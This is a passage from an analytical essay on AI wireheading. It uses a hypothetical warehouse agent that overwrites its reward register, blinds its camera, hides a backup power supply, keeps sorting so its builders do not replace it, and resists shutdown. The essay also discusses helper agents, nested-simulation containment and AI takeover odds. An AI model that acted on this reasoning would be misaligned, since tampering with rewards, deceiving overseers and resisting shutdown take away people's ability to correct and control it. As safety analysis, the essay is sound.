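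The AI can also send the surge and still have its goal pursued afterward. If it can write code to another computer before it destroys itself, it can create a helper agent that cares about the current in the first machine's wire and can pursue that goal without damaging its own planner. Hobson pictured the helper digging the fried circuit boards out of the bin and devoting the resources of the cosmos to protecting and powering them. A commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem* made a similar suggestion about an AI that hacks its reward without destroying itself. The commenter said people would turn such an AI off within a few days, but if it first built another AI to keep its reward at the maximum, it could stay there until the sun burned out.

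A helper like this would be hard to build. The first agent has to give it a goal that stays fixed on another machine's wire, which is much the same problem that human designers face with the first agent. A helper that maximised its own reward signal might seize that signal and ignore the wire. The first agent must also know enough about AI design to attempt the task, and plan far enough ahead for the helper to matter. These conditions make a helper less likely, but one would expect a superintelligent planner to meet them. People who found a burnt-out machine could not safely assume that nothing was still acting on its behalf.

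### Parts that wirehead separately

In all four cases, the agent has one planner with one aim. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who works on AI safety, asked what happens if only some of an agent's parts become superintelligent. He divided the agent into separate modules for interpreting evidence, suggesting plans, predicting their results, valuing those results and making the final decision, and any module could improve without the others.

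A module given far more computing power might start to produce nonsense. If the prediction module began to find human minds in rocks and waterfalls, the AI would become useless but do little harm. If the valuing module became random while the rest stayed competent, the AI would competently pursue a random goal. Marklund and colleagues draw nearly the same contrast with a humanoid robot. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot that maximised the output of an untrained network would do everything it could to rearrange the world to increase that output.

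Armstrong's more worrying case is a decision module that becomes very good at getting high ratings from the valuing module. It might choose actions that later lead the valuing module to inflate its ratings, or rewire that module to do so, and then protect it so the high ratings continue. This could happen even in an agent whose overall utility function is about the real world, which is supposed to make it immune to wireheading. One part of the agent would have taken control of another's signal, while every planning module still worked. A reader of *The Lebowski Theorem* compared this to a bureaucracy in which departments make themselves look better than they are.

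One reply to Armstrong raised the serious objection that designers would normally train the decision module to make the current decision well, and it isn't clear why they would train it to raise the ratings of future decisions. Without a long-term goal, the module has no reason to rewire anything, and any plan to do so would have to go through the valuing module first. Armstrong's scenario therefore requires the decision module to have acquired such a goal, which might come from training but doesn't follow from the division into modules.

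### What being switched off is worth

In several of these cases, the agent's next move depends on the value its formula assigns to being switched off. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) examines this in AIXI and related agents. AIXI predicts with semimeasures, which are like probabilities except that they may add up to less than 1. If the numbers for everything the agent might observe next add up to 0.97, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.03 as the probability that it dies, meaning that it observes nothing more and takes no further actions. They prove that an agent which maximises value treats death exactly like entering a state it can never leave, with a reward of 0 at every step.

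Death has a value of 0 without anyone programming it, because futures in which the agent observes nothing add nothing to the sum. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible result. Martin and colleagues prove that in this case an agent that knows its environment will avoid an action that leads to certain immediate death, provided some other action is worth more than 0. If all rewards are negative, death is the best possible result, and the agent will seek it whenever it can.

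Subtracting 1 from every score in the warehouse shows how odd this is. Sorting now averages −0.2 a day, or −20 in total. In the usual formalism, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which plan is best, but here it does, because being switched off is still worth 0 and now beats sorting by 20. A seized register would show 0, the highest score on the new scale, so an agent with a perfectly secure register would be indifferent to being switched off. If there were any chance that someone would reset the register, the agent would prefer to be switched off. On the original scale, the same agent would compare 100 with 0 and resist being switched off.

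Designers could include the switched-off state in the model and choose its reward, but the resulting machine might not be useful. If each day spent switched off counted as 1, being off would be as good as perfect wireheading and better than honest sorting, so the agent would try to switch itself off from the first day. Martin and colleagues suggest that this could work as a safety device, because an agent that prefers death would destroy itself as soon as it was able to, before it could improve itself into something more dangerous. They admit that such an agent would still be a risk, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem. They also warn that their agents are impossible to compute, and that real ones may behave differently.

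AIXI can never observe its own death, so each risk it survives makes it more confident that the world is safe. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of the chance of dying, on the course it actually follows, tends to 0 whatever the true risk. The result does not cover actions it avoids. If one action is always safe and another is a jump off a cliff, AIXI never jumps, and so learns nothing to weaken its belief that the jump is fatal. By the same logic, an agent that had always left the server room open and survived would worry less and less about the technician, whereas one that had always kept it locked might go on locking it, since it would have no evidence about what happens when the door is open.

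### The designs that builders keep

Some of these agents would stop. Wei Dai also wrote in his reply to Manheim that if a hacked AI isn't motivated to protect itself, its builders will probably shut it down and try a different design. Hobson expected another attempt within a few weeks, unless the first machine had destroyed itself so spectacularly that everyone was frightened. In *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, the newcomer who thought advanced AI would brick itself also expected redesigns, writing that builders who wanted to get past a certain point would have to make it harder and harder for an agent to reach its own reward function.

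Manheim replied that superintelligence is the result of training, so a system has to get through the earlier stages without wireheading. He wasn't sure that a system built without regard for safety could ever do so. Wei Dai found this more plausible than the Lebowski theorem itself, but he did not think it helped much. His reason was that people want AIs that do things, so if hacking gets in the way, ordinary developers will secure the channels that their systems exploit, even if safety researchers refuse to help.

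Evolution has filtered animals in a similar way. Tomasik argues that if a drug is common enough in an organism's surroundings, selection will eventually favour individuals that don't find it very rewarding. When he asked the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2014 whether AIs were likely to wirehead, Schmidhuber pointed out that those which didn't would be the ones to survive. Bach expressed a view close to this in *Joscha Bach and Anthony Aguirre on Digital Physics* (2021), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview. He said that an AI has no need to persist, but systems that do persist tend to be set up to act as if they want to.

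Selection by builders can fail to remove an agent that rewrites its own reward. Builders discard a machine when they see that it has stopped working, and an agent with an intact planner can foresee that. The warehouse agent could overwrite its register and still sort parts every morning to keep the bins full and the technician away, so its builders would have no reason to replace it.

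## Why the agent cannot be certain that it succeeded

After the warehouse agent overwrites its register, it can be nearly sure that it has read a 1. If it is a reward maximiser, it can therefore be nearly sure of today's reward. But with a discount factor of 0.99, today's reward is only 1 of the 100 that the overwrite is worth. The other 99 depend on what the register will show on later days, which the agent has to infer from evidence that could mislead it.

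### What the agent could be wrong about

The write may not have taken effect. Computers often work from a temporary copy of a stored value, and the agent may have changed the copy while the original still holds yesterday's 0.8. The 1 would then disappear the next time the machine refreshed the copy. The agent may also have changed the wrong register, because a cautious designer might install a decoy, or have the planner switch to a backup register whenever the main one disagrees with it. Even if the agent changed the right register, the new value could be lost when a memory chip wears out or the power fails, and the technician, who still has her keys, could change it back.

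The agent's evidence on all these points comes from its sensors and its memory, and either could be wrong. Once it has hung a photograph in front of the camera, it can't use that camera to see whether anyone is standing at the bins. Its memory of locking the server room is a pattern in storage, and someone may have restored that storage from an old backup.

The warehouse might also be a simulation that the designers built to see whether the agent would tamper. If so, the register would show 1 only until the test ended. Commenters on *Superintelligence 12*, a post for an online group reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), discussed using this doubt as a safety measure. Designers would nest test environments inside one another, so that an AI that broke out of one could not tell whether it had reached the real world. One commenter compared the AI to the innermost of a set of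 Russian dolls, since it could never be sure that it had escaped the last layer and could safely turn on its makers.

Another commenter thought an AI would see through this quickly by doing physics. If you hold a second mirror up to a bathroom mirror, you see yourself many times, whereas a program that simulates light stops tracing each ray after a fixed number of reflections. A reply pointed out that the AI would need to know what real physics looks like. This objection is strong if the AI learned all its physics inside the simulation. The mirrors could at most expose a crude simulation, and a normal result would not prove that the room was real.

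### Checks that can themselves fail

Checking cannot make the agent certain that it succeeded, because each check can also go wrong. A second reading of the register travels along the same wires as the first, so a fault in them could affect both. If the agent installs another sensor, that sensor may be faulty, and the program it writes to compare the two may have a bug.

The agent can still reduce its doubt by checking. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the overwrite failed, and a check detects nine failures in ten and never raises a false alarm. If the check finds nothing, the chance of failure falls to about 0.1%. If a second check of the same quality, with independent errors, also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.01%. More checks like these can lower it further, but never to zero.

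Independent checks are hard to get. If both checks use the same camera, and the problem is something the camera can't see, the second check will miss it too. The chance of failure then stays near 0.1% however often the agent looks. The agent would learn more from a different kind of check, such as a current meter on the register's power line, but it may need new equipment for that.

A second regress doesn't prevent the agent from acting. If the agent is 99.9% sure that the register is safe, it could check whether it really is 99.9% sure, then check that conclusion too, and so on without end. It doesn't need these checks to act, because the planner can multiply values by the probabilities it has without holding any belief about those probabilities. Doubts about the agent's own reasoning matter only if they would change the probabilities or the plan.

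### The agent that wanted a million paperclips

In Bostrom's best-known illustration, an AI's only goal is a finite one, to make at least a million paperclips. The AI may keep acting even after it has made them, counted them and got the right total, because it still cannot be certain that it succeeded.

In a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, John Danaher quotes Bostrom's answer that a sensible Bayesian agent "would never assign exactly zero probability" to the hypothesis that it has failed. A Bayesian agent updates its beliefs on new evidence using the rules of probability. Whether there are a million paperclips is a question about the world, and the AI has only uncertain perceptual evidence about it. It may have miscounted, or its memory of making them may be false. So it keeps making paperclips to reduce the remaining chance of failure, however small. Bostrom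 also imagines it building a huge computer to help it think of obscure ways it might have failed.

Unless its designers add an instruction to halt, an expected-utility maximiser halts only if no other action has a higher expected value. One objection is that an ordinary program that finds the prime factors of a number prints them and halts, without checking whether a stray electrical fault has corrupted the answer. But that program halts because a programmer wrote an instruction to halt at that point.

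In the same part of his book, Bostrom discusses a reward maximiser that wireheads. Danaher likens it to a junkie who puts a great deal of time and ingenuity into getting the next fix, except that the AI would take control of all available resources to do it. As the comparison shows, the wirehead's doubts are more ordinary than the paperclip maker's, because it only has to consider that someone might cut the power next year, while a paperclip maker with a million paperclips in front of it must take seriously the idea that it has imagined them.

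Danaher was unsure how to assess Bostrom's replies to his critics, because they rely on so many remote possibilities and it is hard to know how seriously to take each one. That is a reasonable worry about predicting what a real AI would do. In an expected-utility calculation, though, a remote possibility is just one with a low probability. The agent can neglect it only if the probability is exactly zero, or if acting on it would lose more expected utility than it gained.

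### Probabilities of 0 and 1

In statistics, Cromwell's rule is the advice to avoid assigning probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 asked the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Most people who accept the rule make an exception for logical truths, such as "either the register reads 1 or it doesn't".

Odds make the reason for the rule easier to see. A probability P corresponds to odds of P/(1 − P), so a 99% chance that the overwrite worked is 99 to 1. When the agent gets new evidence, it multiplies these odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the overwrite worked than if it failed. A test result that is 100 times more likely if the overwrite worked would raise the odds to 9,900 to 1, a probability of about 0.9999. Another result like it would raise them to 990,000 to 1. Certainty corresponds to infinite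 odds, which no finite number of such results can produce.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recommends also taking the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication into addition. On this scale, measured in decibels, 0.502 and 0.503 are about 0.02 decibels apart, while 0.9999 and 0.99999 are 10 apart, even though the second pair is closer together as probabilities. The distance between two points is the amount of evidence needed to move from one to the other. Because 0 and 1 are infinitely far away, in opposite directions, Yudkowsky proposes not counting them as probabilities.

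The wirehead's situation doesn't depend on that last step, which mathematically inclined readers objected to with some justification. The agent can assign a probability of 1 to every logical truth and still have some doubt about the power supply. The readers objected because standard probability theory requires the probabilities of all possible outcomes to add up to 1, and Yudkowsky accepts that excluding 1 would mean deriving some familiar theorems again.

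### Does rationality require the doubt?

Philosophers call the stricter form of Cromwell's rule regularity. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran, 2014) defines it as the principle that a rational agent has a credence (degree of belief) of 0 in a proposition only if the proposition is true in none of the possibilities the agent leaves open.

The blog post *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) gives a betting argument for regularity. It starts from the usual assumption that your credence in a proposition fixes the price at which you may buy or sell a bet on it. If your credence is 0, you may sell for nothing a bet that obliges you to pay £1 if the proposition is true. You could lose money on this deal but could not gain any. Similarly, an agent with zero credence that the technician will visit could agree to forfeit a day's reward if she comes and get nothing in return if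 she doesn't. A full Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money in every possible world, whereas this deal loses only in some, so the post calls the argument an "almost" Dutch book. The argument is also weaker because a credence of 0 permits the agent to take the deal but gives it no positive reason to.

David Lewis offered two further arguments, both about learning. The probability of A given B is usually defined as the probability that both are true divided by the probability of B. If B has a probability of 0, the agent would have to divide by zero, so it could not learn that B is true. If A has a probability of 0, evidence that had a positive probability can never raise it. Lewis thought it would be unreasonably stubborn for an agent to refuse to believe something no matter what the evidence was. Timothy Williamson used a similar argument against the Bayesian picture of probability itself.

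Easwaran replies that both arguments depend on that definition. Karl Popper and others treated conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by a division. On this approach, an agent can have a credence in A given B even when B has a probability of 0, and learning B can raise its credence in A from 0 to a high value. Someone might object that humans never learn propositions with probability 0 as evidence. Easwaran answers that, if so, an agent that only such evidence could persuade is not stubborn.

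The hardest cases for regularity involve infinity. If a fair coin is tossed once a second for ever, any positive number seems too high for the probability, x, that every toss lands heads. Lewis and Brian Skyrms suggested using infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than any positive ordinary number. Williamson argued in 2007 that these don't help. For every toss to land heads, the first must land heads, which has a probability of 1/2, and so must all the rest. The remaining tosses form another endless series just like the full one, so the probability that they all land heads should also be x. Then x = x/2, and the only solution is 0.

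In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* (2012), Alan Hájek rebuts the main defences of regularity as a requirement of rationality and then argues against it directly. Easwaran is more cautious. He thinks infinitesimals have more structure than ordinary credences, but he doesn't claim a definitive case against regularity. The debate continued in Thong's *Not staying regular?* (2025), which sets out four claims in this area, at least three of which have had defenders, and shows that they cannot all be true.

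The wireheading argument doesn't need a verdict on regularity. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, notes that the cases philosophers discuss most, such as infinite coin tosses, don't come up in scientific practice, though some other cases do. Unlike an infinite run of heads, blown fuses and technicians' visits happen at ordinary rates that anyone could estimate, and an agent that gave them a probability of exactly 0 would be ignoring its evidence. A programmer could still build such an agent, even if it violated a norm of rationality.

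### What a check is worth

The remaining doubt gives the agent a reason to act only if some action would make success more likely. Popular accounts often skip this step. The summary in *Superintelligence 12*, for example, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips, and which always gains more by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping. But that agent's goal doesn't include certainty, so if ten paperclips exist, its utility is the same whether it is 90% or 99.99% sure of them.

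The agent also cannot expect a check to raise its confidence on average. Suppose the overwrite has a 1% chance of having failed, and the check catches 90% of failures and gives no false alarms. The check has a 0.9% chance of raising an alarm, which would lower the agent's confidence in the overwrite to 0, and a 99.1% chance of raising none, which would increase it to about 0.99899. The average is 0.991 × 0.99899 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99, the same as before the check. This holds for every check, because if the agent could predict that a check would raise its confidence on average, it should already have been more confident.

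A check is useful when the agent can act on a bad result. Suppose the agent can redo a failed overwrite, and this works 95% of the time.

| Overwrite | Check | Probability | Probability that it works afterwards, without repair | Probability that it works afterwards, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked | No alarm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Failed | Alarm | 0.009 | 0 | 0.00855 |
| Failed | No alarm | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
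| Total | | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99855 |

The whole gain, 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.00855, comes from the middle row, so the check is worth nothing if the agent has no way to make the repair. If a working overwrite is worth 100 and a failed one is worth 0, the check and the repair together are worth 0.855, a little more than the agent earned from an average day of honest sorting.

Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information. It is the expected value of the best plan with the information minus the expected value of the best plan without it. For an ideal agent, information that takes no time or resources to get never has negative value, because the agent can ignore it. But the information has no value if no possible result would change what the agent does next. If the goal had been a million paperclips by midnight, a recount at one minute past would be worthless, since the agent could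 no longer make up a shortfall.

A check can be worthless even if the agent can try to repair a failure afterwards. Suppose the check also raises a false alarm 20% of the time when the register is fine, and that redoing the overwrite on a healthy register breaks it 5% of the time. After an alarm, the chance of a real failure is only about 4.3%. Redoing the overwrite would then add about 0.041 to the probability of a working register by fixing failures, and subtract about 0.048 by breaking registers that already worked. The agent should therefore leave the register alone even after an alarm, so it has no reason to run the check.

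Bostrom's own examples don't depend on a desire for certainty. The AI that must make at least a million paperclips makes more of them, and each extra one raises the chance that the total is high enough. In an earlier version, where the goal is 32 paperclips, the agent inspects them and corrects any faults it finds. Recounting matters most when the goal is an exact number, because extra paperclips would then spoil the result. The warehouse agent is closer to the million-paperclip AI. It could install a backup battery without finding out whether the main supply is about to fail, so one might expect it to spend more time reinforcing the register than inspecting it.

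An agent rewarded for its own confidence would be an exception, but it could become confident more easily by overwriting its beliefs.

### When a probability rounds to 1

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a probability that should be just under 1 can become exactly 1. The usual 64-bit format rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ to 1, and one 16-bit format common in neural networks rounds even 0.999 to 1. A machine can therefore violate Cromwell's rule even if its designers intended it to comply.

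How soon this happens depends on how the programmer writes the calculation. A 64-bit number can hold a failure probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰ if the program stores the chance of failure instead of the chance of success. Rounding can still erase the difference between two plans when the planner adds up the value of each. Just below 100, neighbouring 64-bit numbers are about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ apart, so a precaution that adds much less than that leaves the total unchanged, and guarding the register would score exactly 100, the same as doing nothing.

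With 64-bit numbers, the agent would rarely have good grounds for putting the chance of losing the register below one in a hundred million billion. It would have to be almost as sure that its model of the world was complete. With 16-bit numbers, a few successful checks might be enough to justify the less extreme estimate needed.

Once the totals are equal, the agent is indifferent between acting and stopping, just as it would be if the register were certain to read 1 forever. It stops only if its software breaks ties in favour of stopping. If a planner breaks ties by taking the first option on its list, and that option is "inspect the lock", it keeps inspecting the lock for as long as the tie lasts.

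The tie may not last, either. An agent that recalculates its probabilities from the full record of evidence could return to 0.998 when the technician's van arrives, and would then start defending the register again. An agent that stores only its latest probability and updates from there would stay at 1, because ordinary evidence cannot change a probability of 1. It would still be certain that nothing could go wrong when she walked in, and whether it got in her way would depend on the tie-breaking rule.

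## When a small gain in probability is worth more action

An agent that can't eliminate the chance of losing its register may still be able to reduce it. An expected-utility maximiser acts as long as any available action gives it a higher expected total than doing nothing, however small the gain.

Suppose the warehouse agent has overwritten its register, and the server has a reset button that someone might lean on by accident. Taping a piece of cardboard over the button would cut the chance of losing the reward from 1% a day to 0.999%. Few people would bother for so small a gain, but the agent's utility depends only on the numbers it will read in the register. It therefore has no reason to save the cardboard, the electricity or an hour of the arms' time unless it could protect the register better by using them for something else.

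Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, makes much the same point as Bostrom's example of the million paperclips. He takes the cartoon *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and imagines that the broom maximises an expected score that depends only on whether the cauldron is full. If the broom is 99.9% sure that it is full and has resources to spare, it will look for ways to use them to raise that probability. It might fetch more water in case the cauldron leaks, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim.

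Soares writes that the broom will "always" do this, which is a little too strong, because some spare resources can't raise the probability at all. For example, a recount can't help an agent that has no time left to make up a shortfall.

### Actions that make things worse

The agent has to count everything an action would lead to, including how other people would respond. Suppose the technician accounts for 0.4 percentage points of the 1% daily hazard, because she sometimes comes in and resets things. Barring the door would remove that risk, but managers who found it barred might cut the power, which would add 0.7 points. The hazard would rise to 1.3%, so the agent leaves the door open.

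The forum post *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* applies this reasoning to an AI takeover. In its example, developers give an AI a reward of 1 at the end of every task unless they catch it undermining their control, and the AI would not trade a guaranteed 1 for anything with more than a 1% chance of 0. If the AI has no more ambitious goals, it will try to take over only if it thinks its chance of success is more than about 0.99 times the probability that the developers will keep giving it the reward. An AI that is 95% sure they will would need about a 94% chance of success. The post accepts that this would not restrain an AI vastly more powerful than its developers, whose chance of success could be higher.

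Retaliation may rule out only some of the agent's actions. The agent could install a second power supply behind the shelving, where nobody would notice it. Once that was running, the managers could no longer hurt the agent by cutting the main supply, and barring the door might become worthwhile. To conclude that the agent will do nothing, one has to show that every available action fails the test, including actions that help only as the first step of a longer plan.

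### How much a lower hazard rate is worth

The size of the gain matters when the agent has to give something up for it, such as days of reward. Suppose the agent reads a 1 today, and on each later day has a probability h of losing the reward for good. The chance that it still has the reward after t days is (1 − h)ᵗ. With the discount factor γ, the expected total is

1 + γ(1 − h) + γ²(1 − h)² + … = 1/(1 − γ(1 − h))

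The table gives this value for a patient agent and an impatient one. The numbers are illustrative and aren't estimates for any real machine.

| Daily hazard rate | Value with γ = 0.999 | Value with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91 | 1.980 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 1.998 |
| 0.01% | 909 | 1.9998 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 2 |

The patient agent would do a lot to get from the first row to the third. Suppose it has to give up 100 days of reward to build defences that cut the hazard from 1% to 0.01%. The secured reward is then worth 0.999¹⁰⁰ × 909, or about 823, compared with 91 if the agent collects reward from the register without building defences. It would accept a delay of up to about 2,300 days, more than six years.

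That calculation assumes nothing can stop the agent while it builds. If it also runs a 1% daily risk of losing everything during the work, its chance of finishing is about 37%, and the plan is worth about 301. This is still more than three times the value of doing nothing, but the longest delay the agent would accept drops to about 208 days.

The impatient agent would not give up even one day's reward to remove the hazard. If it skipped today's reward and removed the hazard completely, it would get 0.5 × 2 = 1, compared with 1.98 if it did nothing. But if it could remove the hazard without missing any reward, it would, because 2 is more than 1.98. Impatience reduces how much reward an agent will give up for safety, but an impatient reward maximiser could still keep taking small precautions as long as it didn't have to miss any reward to take them.

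For the patient agent, the gain from halving the hazard first grows and then shrinks as the register becomes safer. Halving it from 1% to 0.5% adds about 76 to the total, while halving it from 0.1% to 0.05% adds about 167. An agent with a fairly secure register may therefore have more to gain from its next round of work than it had from the first. Halving the hazard from 0.01% to 0.005% adds only about 43, and once the hazard is one in a million, removing it entirely would add only about 1, the same as a single day of perfect reward.

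### Discounting, uncertainty and the horizon

In the formula, γ and 1 − h appear only as a product, so an agent that discounts by 1% a day and faces no hazard values the register exactly as much as one that doesn't discount but faces a 1% daily hazard. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) state this equivalence in general terms in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. They build on Sozou's 1998 explanation of discounting as an allowance for the chance that one won't survive to collect a reward. For a known, constant hazard rate λ in continuous time, the matching discount factor is γ = e^(−λ). As λ rises from near zero to very high, the agent goes from being far-sighted to caring about almost nothing but the present.

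The hazard and the discount factor are equivalent when valuing a given plan, but the agent can change only the hazard, for example by fitting a better lock. The discount factor is a fixed number in the planner, so the patient agent's total can't exceed 1,000 however well it defends itself. How the designers represent danger therefore matters. If they put all the danger into a fixed discount factor and the agent's model of the world contains no power cuts or technicians, the planner assigns no value to a lock. An agent whose model includes the technician can predict what the lock would do.

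Uncertainty about the hazard makes the future count for more. Suppose the patient agent thinks the true hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The value is 91 in the first case and 909 in the second, for an average of 500. If the agent used the average hazard of 0.505%, it would calculate a value of only about 165. The average of 500 is higher because most of it comes from the case in which the register is safe and lasts for years. Sozou showed that one particular spread of beliefs about the hazard produces hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away shrinks to 1/(1 + kt) of its value, for some positive k. Over long periods, that fraction falls more slowly than γᵗ. As Fedus and colleagues note, experiments have found the same pattern in people, rats and pigeons.

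A horizon set at a fixed date can end the incentive altogether. An agent that counts rewards only until Friday evening has nothing left to gain once it has read Friday's number, so it is then indifferent between all its options. If each morning it counts the next seven days, there is always a later reward to protect. It won't start a wall that takes a month to build, but it may well spend every day on precautions that help within the week. Fedus and colleagues describe how an ordinary discount factor also creates an "effective horizon", and an agent neglects rewards far beyond it. This limit is softer because the weight on distant rewards becomes tiny but never reaches zero.

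### When resources have a price

The agent can have a reason to stop before its options run out if its utility function penalizes each unit of resource it uses. The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker studied this trade-off in people in a 1972 paper on self-protection, which means spending effort or money to make a loss less likely without making it smaller. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, their condition is that a person should continue until the marginal gain from a lower probability of loss equals the marginal cost, which is the utility given up by having less income whether or not the loss happens.

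A reward maximiser that loses no utility by making an effort will keep increasing its effort until more would no longer reduce the probability of losing its reward.

To see what a price does, let keeping the register be worth 1 and losing it be worth 0, and let the risk of losing it start at 0.01. The agent can use x units of some resource, each of which costs it L. It chooses x to maximise

1 − risk(x) − Lx

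and stops when another unit would reduce the risk by less than L. The result depends on how the risk falls. If it falls as exp(−x), every unit removes about 63% of whatever risk is left. If it falls as 1/(1 + x), the first unit halves the risk, but the hundredth removes only 1% of what remains.

| Risk after x units | Price per unit, L | Units used | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 × exp(−x) | 10⁻⁶ | about 9 | 10⁻⁶ |
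| 0.01 × exp(−x) | 10⁻¹² | about 23 | 10⁻¹² |
| 0.01/(1 + x) | 10⁻⁶ | 99 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.01/(1 + x) | 10⁻¹² | about 100,000 | 10⁻⁷ |

When the penalty per unit is a million times lower, the agent uses 14 more units in the first case but about a thousand times as many in the second. So a small penalty might contain the agent very well or hardly at all, and the designers who set it would need to know which kind of curve applied. The penalty also makes no difference if the agent runs out of units before it would choose to stop. An agent in the last row that could get only 50,000 units would use all of them, just as it would with no penalty.

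The economics of computer security uses the same kinds of curve. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) describes Gordon and Loeb's 2002 model, in which a firm weighs the cost of protecting its data against the expected loss from a breach. For the two families of curves they considered, the best investment never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The agent's initial expected loss is 0.01, so its best investment would be at most about 0.0037.

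This result limits the total utility an agent will give up for resources, but not the amount of resources it will use. If each unit lowers utility by 10⁻¹², an agent willing to give up 0.0037 could use 3.7 billion units. The result also applies only to an agent whose utility falls when it uses resources. A firm meets this condition because the money for a firewall comes out of its profits, but the warehouse agent meets it only if someone has built a penalty for resource use into its utility.

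If defense requires giving up something it values, the agent may also leave a badly exposed register undefended. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) points out that, for one of Gordon and Loeb's families of breach-probability functions, a firm shouldn't invest in security if its data is already fairly safe, or if the data is so vulnerable that protecting it would cost too much.

### Bounded and binary rewards

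An agent might keep acting even after it has reached its maximum reward. *Mild optimization*, a page on an AI forum's wiki, gives the example of an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Like the broom, this AI might go on to paint every car it could reach if that made it slightly more likely that at least one was pink.

With a binary reward like this, the expected reward is the probability of getting a 1. With other bounded rewards, an agent may do better with a lower reading that it is more likely to keep. Suppose a perfect score makes the warehouse managers suspicious, so the agent has a 94% chance of keeping a reading of 1 but a 99.9% chance of keeping a reading of 0.95. The lower reading has an expected reward of about 0.949, compared with 0.94 for the perfect one, so an agent with an ordinary bounded reward would forge the 0.95. An agent with a binary reward,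 which gets nothing for a reading below 1, would forge the perfect score despite the greater risk of discovery. Either agent can still gain by making its chosen reading safer.

A bound limits how much the agent can still gain. If the patient agent's register is worth 909 out of a possible 1,000, no further precaution can be worth more than 91. A fairly small penalty or threat may then be enough to deter the agent from taking one.

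A grid-world experiment gives an idea of how small the gain can be. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) built an agent with three artificial needs that grow over time, such as a need to pick things up. The agent gets reward for relieving these needs and for reaching a goal behind a locked door. The total reward from relief can never exceed 0.75 per attempt, because the agent can only relieve the need it started with plus whatever has built up, and the build-up lowers its reward. The agent also has a button that resets all the needs to zero.

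Metoyer calculated that the best plan in a simplified version of the grid is to press the button once if the needs grow slowly and twice if they grow faster, then go to the goal. Tampering adds only 0.012 to the total in the first case and 0.048 in the second, and the best plan leaves the button alone if each press carries a penalty of more than 0.0114 or 0.035, respectively. This penalty applies to the tampering itself rather than to defending a seized reward, but in both cases a small penalty is enough to cancel a small gain.

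The agents Metoyer trained did not find this plan. In a larger grid, they learned to reach the goal in 71 of 80 training runs without the button but in only 2 of 80 with it, even though abandoning the goal earned them less. Metoyer treats this as a failure of learning. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, well above both thresholds, the agents reached the goal in every run where Metoyer tried it. A bound on the reward limits what an ideal planner can gain by tampering, but a trained agent may not behave like an ideal planner.

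### Rewards without a bound

If the agent values the number in the register without limit, it can gain by making the register bigger. The wireheading agent in *AIXIjs* is limited to about 10¹⁶ because the software can't reliably hold larger whole numbers, but a physical machine could get more memory. Each extra binary digit roughly doubles the largest number a register can hold, so ten more digits multiply it by about a thousand.

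When its reward was capped, the patient agent could gain at most 91 from all further precautions combined. With an expandable register, one more digit is worth about 909, and each digit after that is worth twice as much as the one before. The agent therefore has reason to keep building more memory as well as to defend what it already has.

Threats also deter an uncapped agent much less. Suppose an agent could try to seize a chip factory, with a 2% chance of success, and people would permanently destroy the agent if it failed. A capped agent would compare 909, the value of not trying, with at most 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, and leave the factory alone. If the factory would allow an uncapped agent to add ten digits, the attempt is worth about 0.02 × 1,024 × 909, or 18,600, so it goes ahead. A fixed penalty per unit of resource also matters less as the reward grows. If keeping the register is worth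 10¹⁶ instead of 1, an agent facing the slower of the two risk curves, with a penalty of 10⁻⁶ per unit, would use about 10 billion units instead of 99.

In an idealised model, the sum can even become infinite. If the agent adds one binary digit a day, its reward doubles daily, which outweighs a discount of 0.1% and a hazard of 1%, so each day adds more to the expected total than the day before. Two such plans would both have infinite value, and the agent could no longer use the rule to choose between them. A real machine could build only finite memory, so its total would be finite, but it might be large enough to justify almost any gamble that could lead to more memory.

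The agent's behavior therefore depends largely on where the designers put the upper limit. If the reward stops at 1 only because the register can't hold a larger number, the limit is part of the hardware and the agent can remove it. If the planner itself treats any reading above 1 as exactly 1, the agent gains nothing from a bigger register. An agent that judges changes to itself by its current utility function would also have no reason to remove that rule from its planner.

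### What "never stops" assumes

In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter describe an agent that looks through a camera at a box displaying a number between 0 and 1. The agent can hold a piece of paper in front of the box and learn that its reward follows what the camera sees. They argue that it then "will never stop trying" to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1 forever, because it can always use more energy to reduce the risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans.

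For a reward maximiser, this conclusion follows if all of the following hold at every point in the future:

- The agent takes the plan with the highest expected reward it can find, and doesn't settle for one that is merely good enough.
- It still counts some future reward, and it isn't certain of getting it.
- At least one available action would make the expected reward higher than doing nothing would, once the agent has allowed for retaliation, accidents and any reward it has to give up.
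- Its utility subtracts nothing for that action, or subtracts less than the action gains.
- The planner still works, finds the action and calculates precisely enough to detect the gain.

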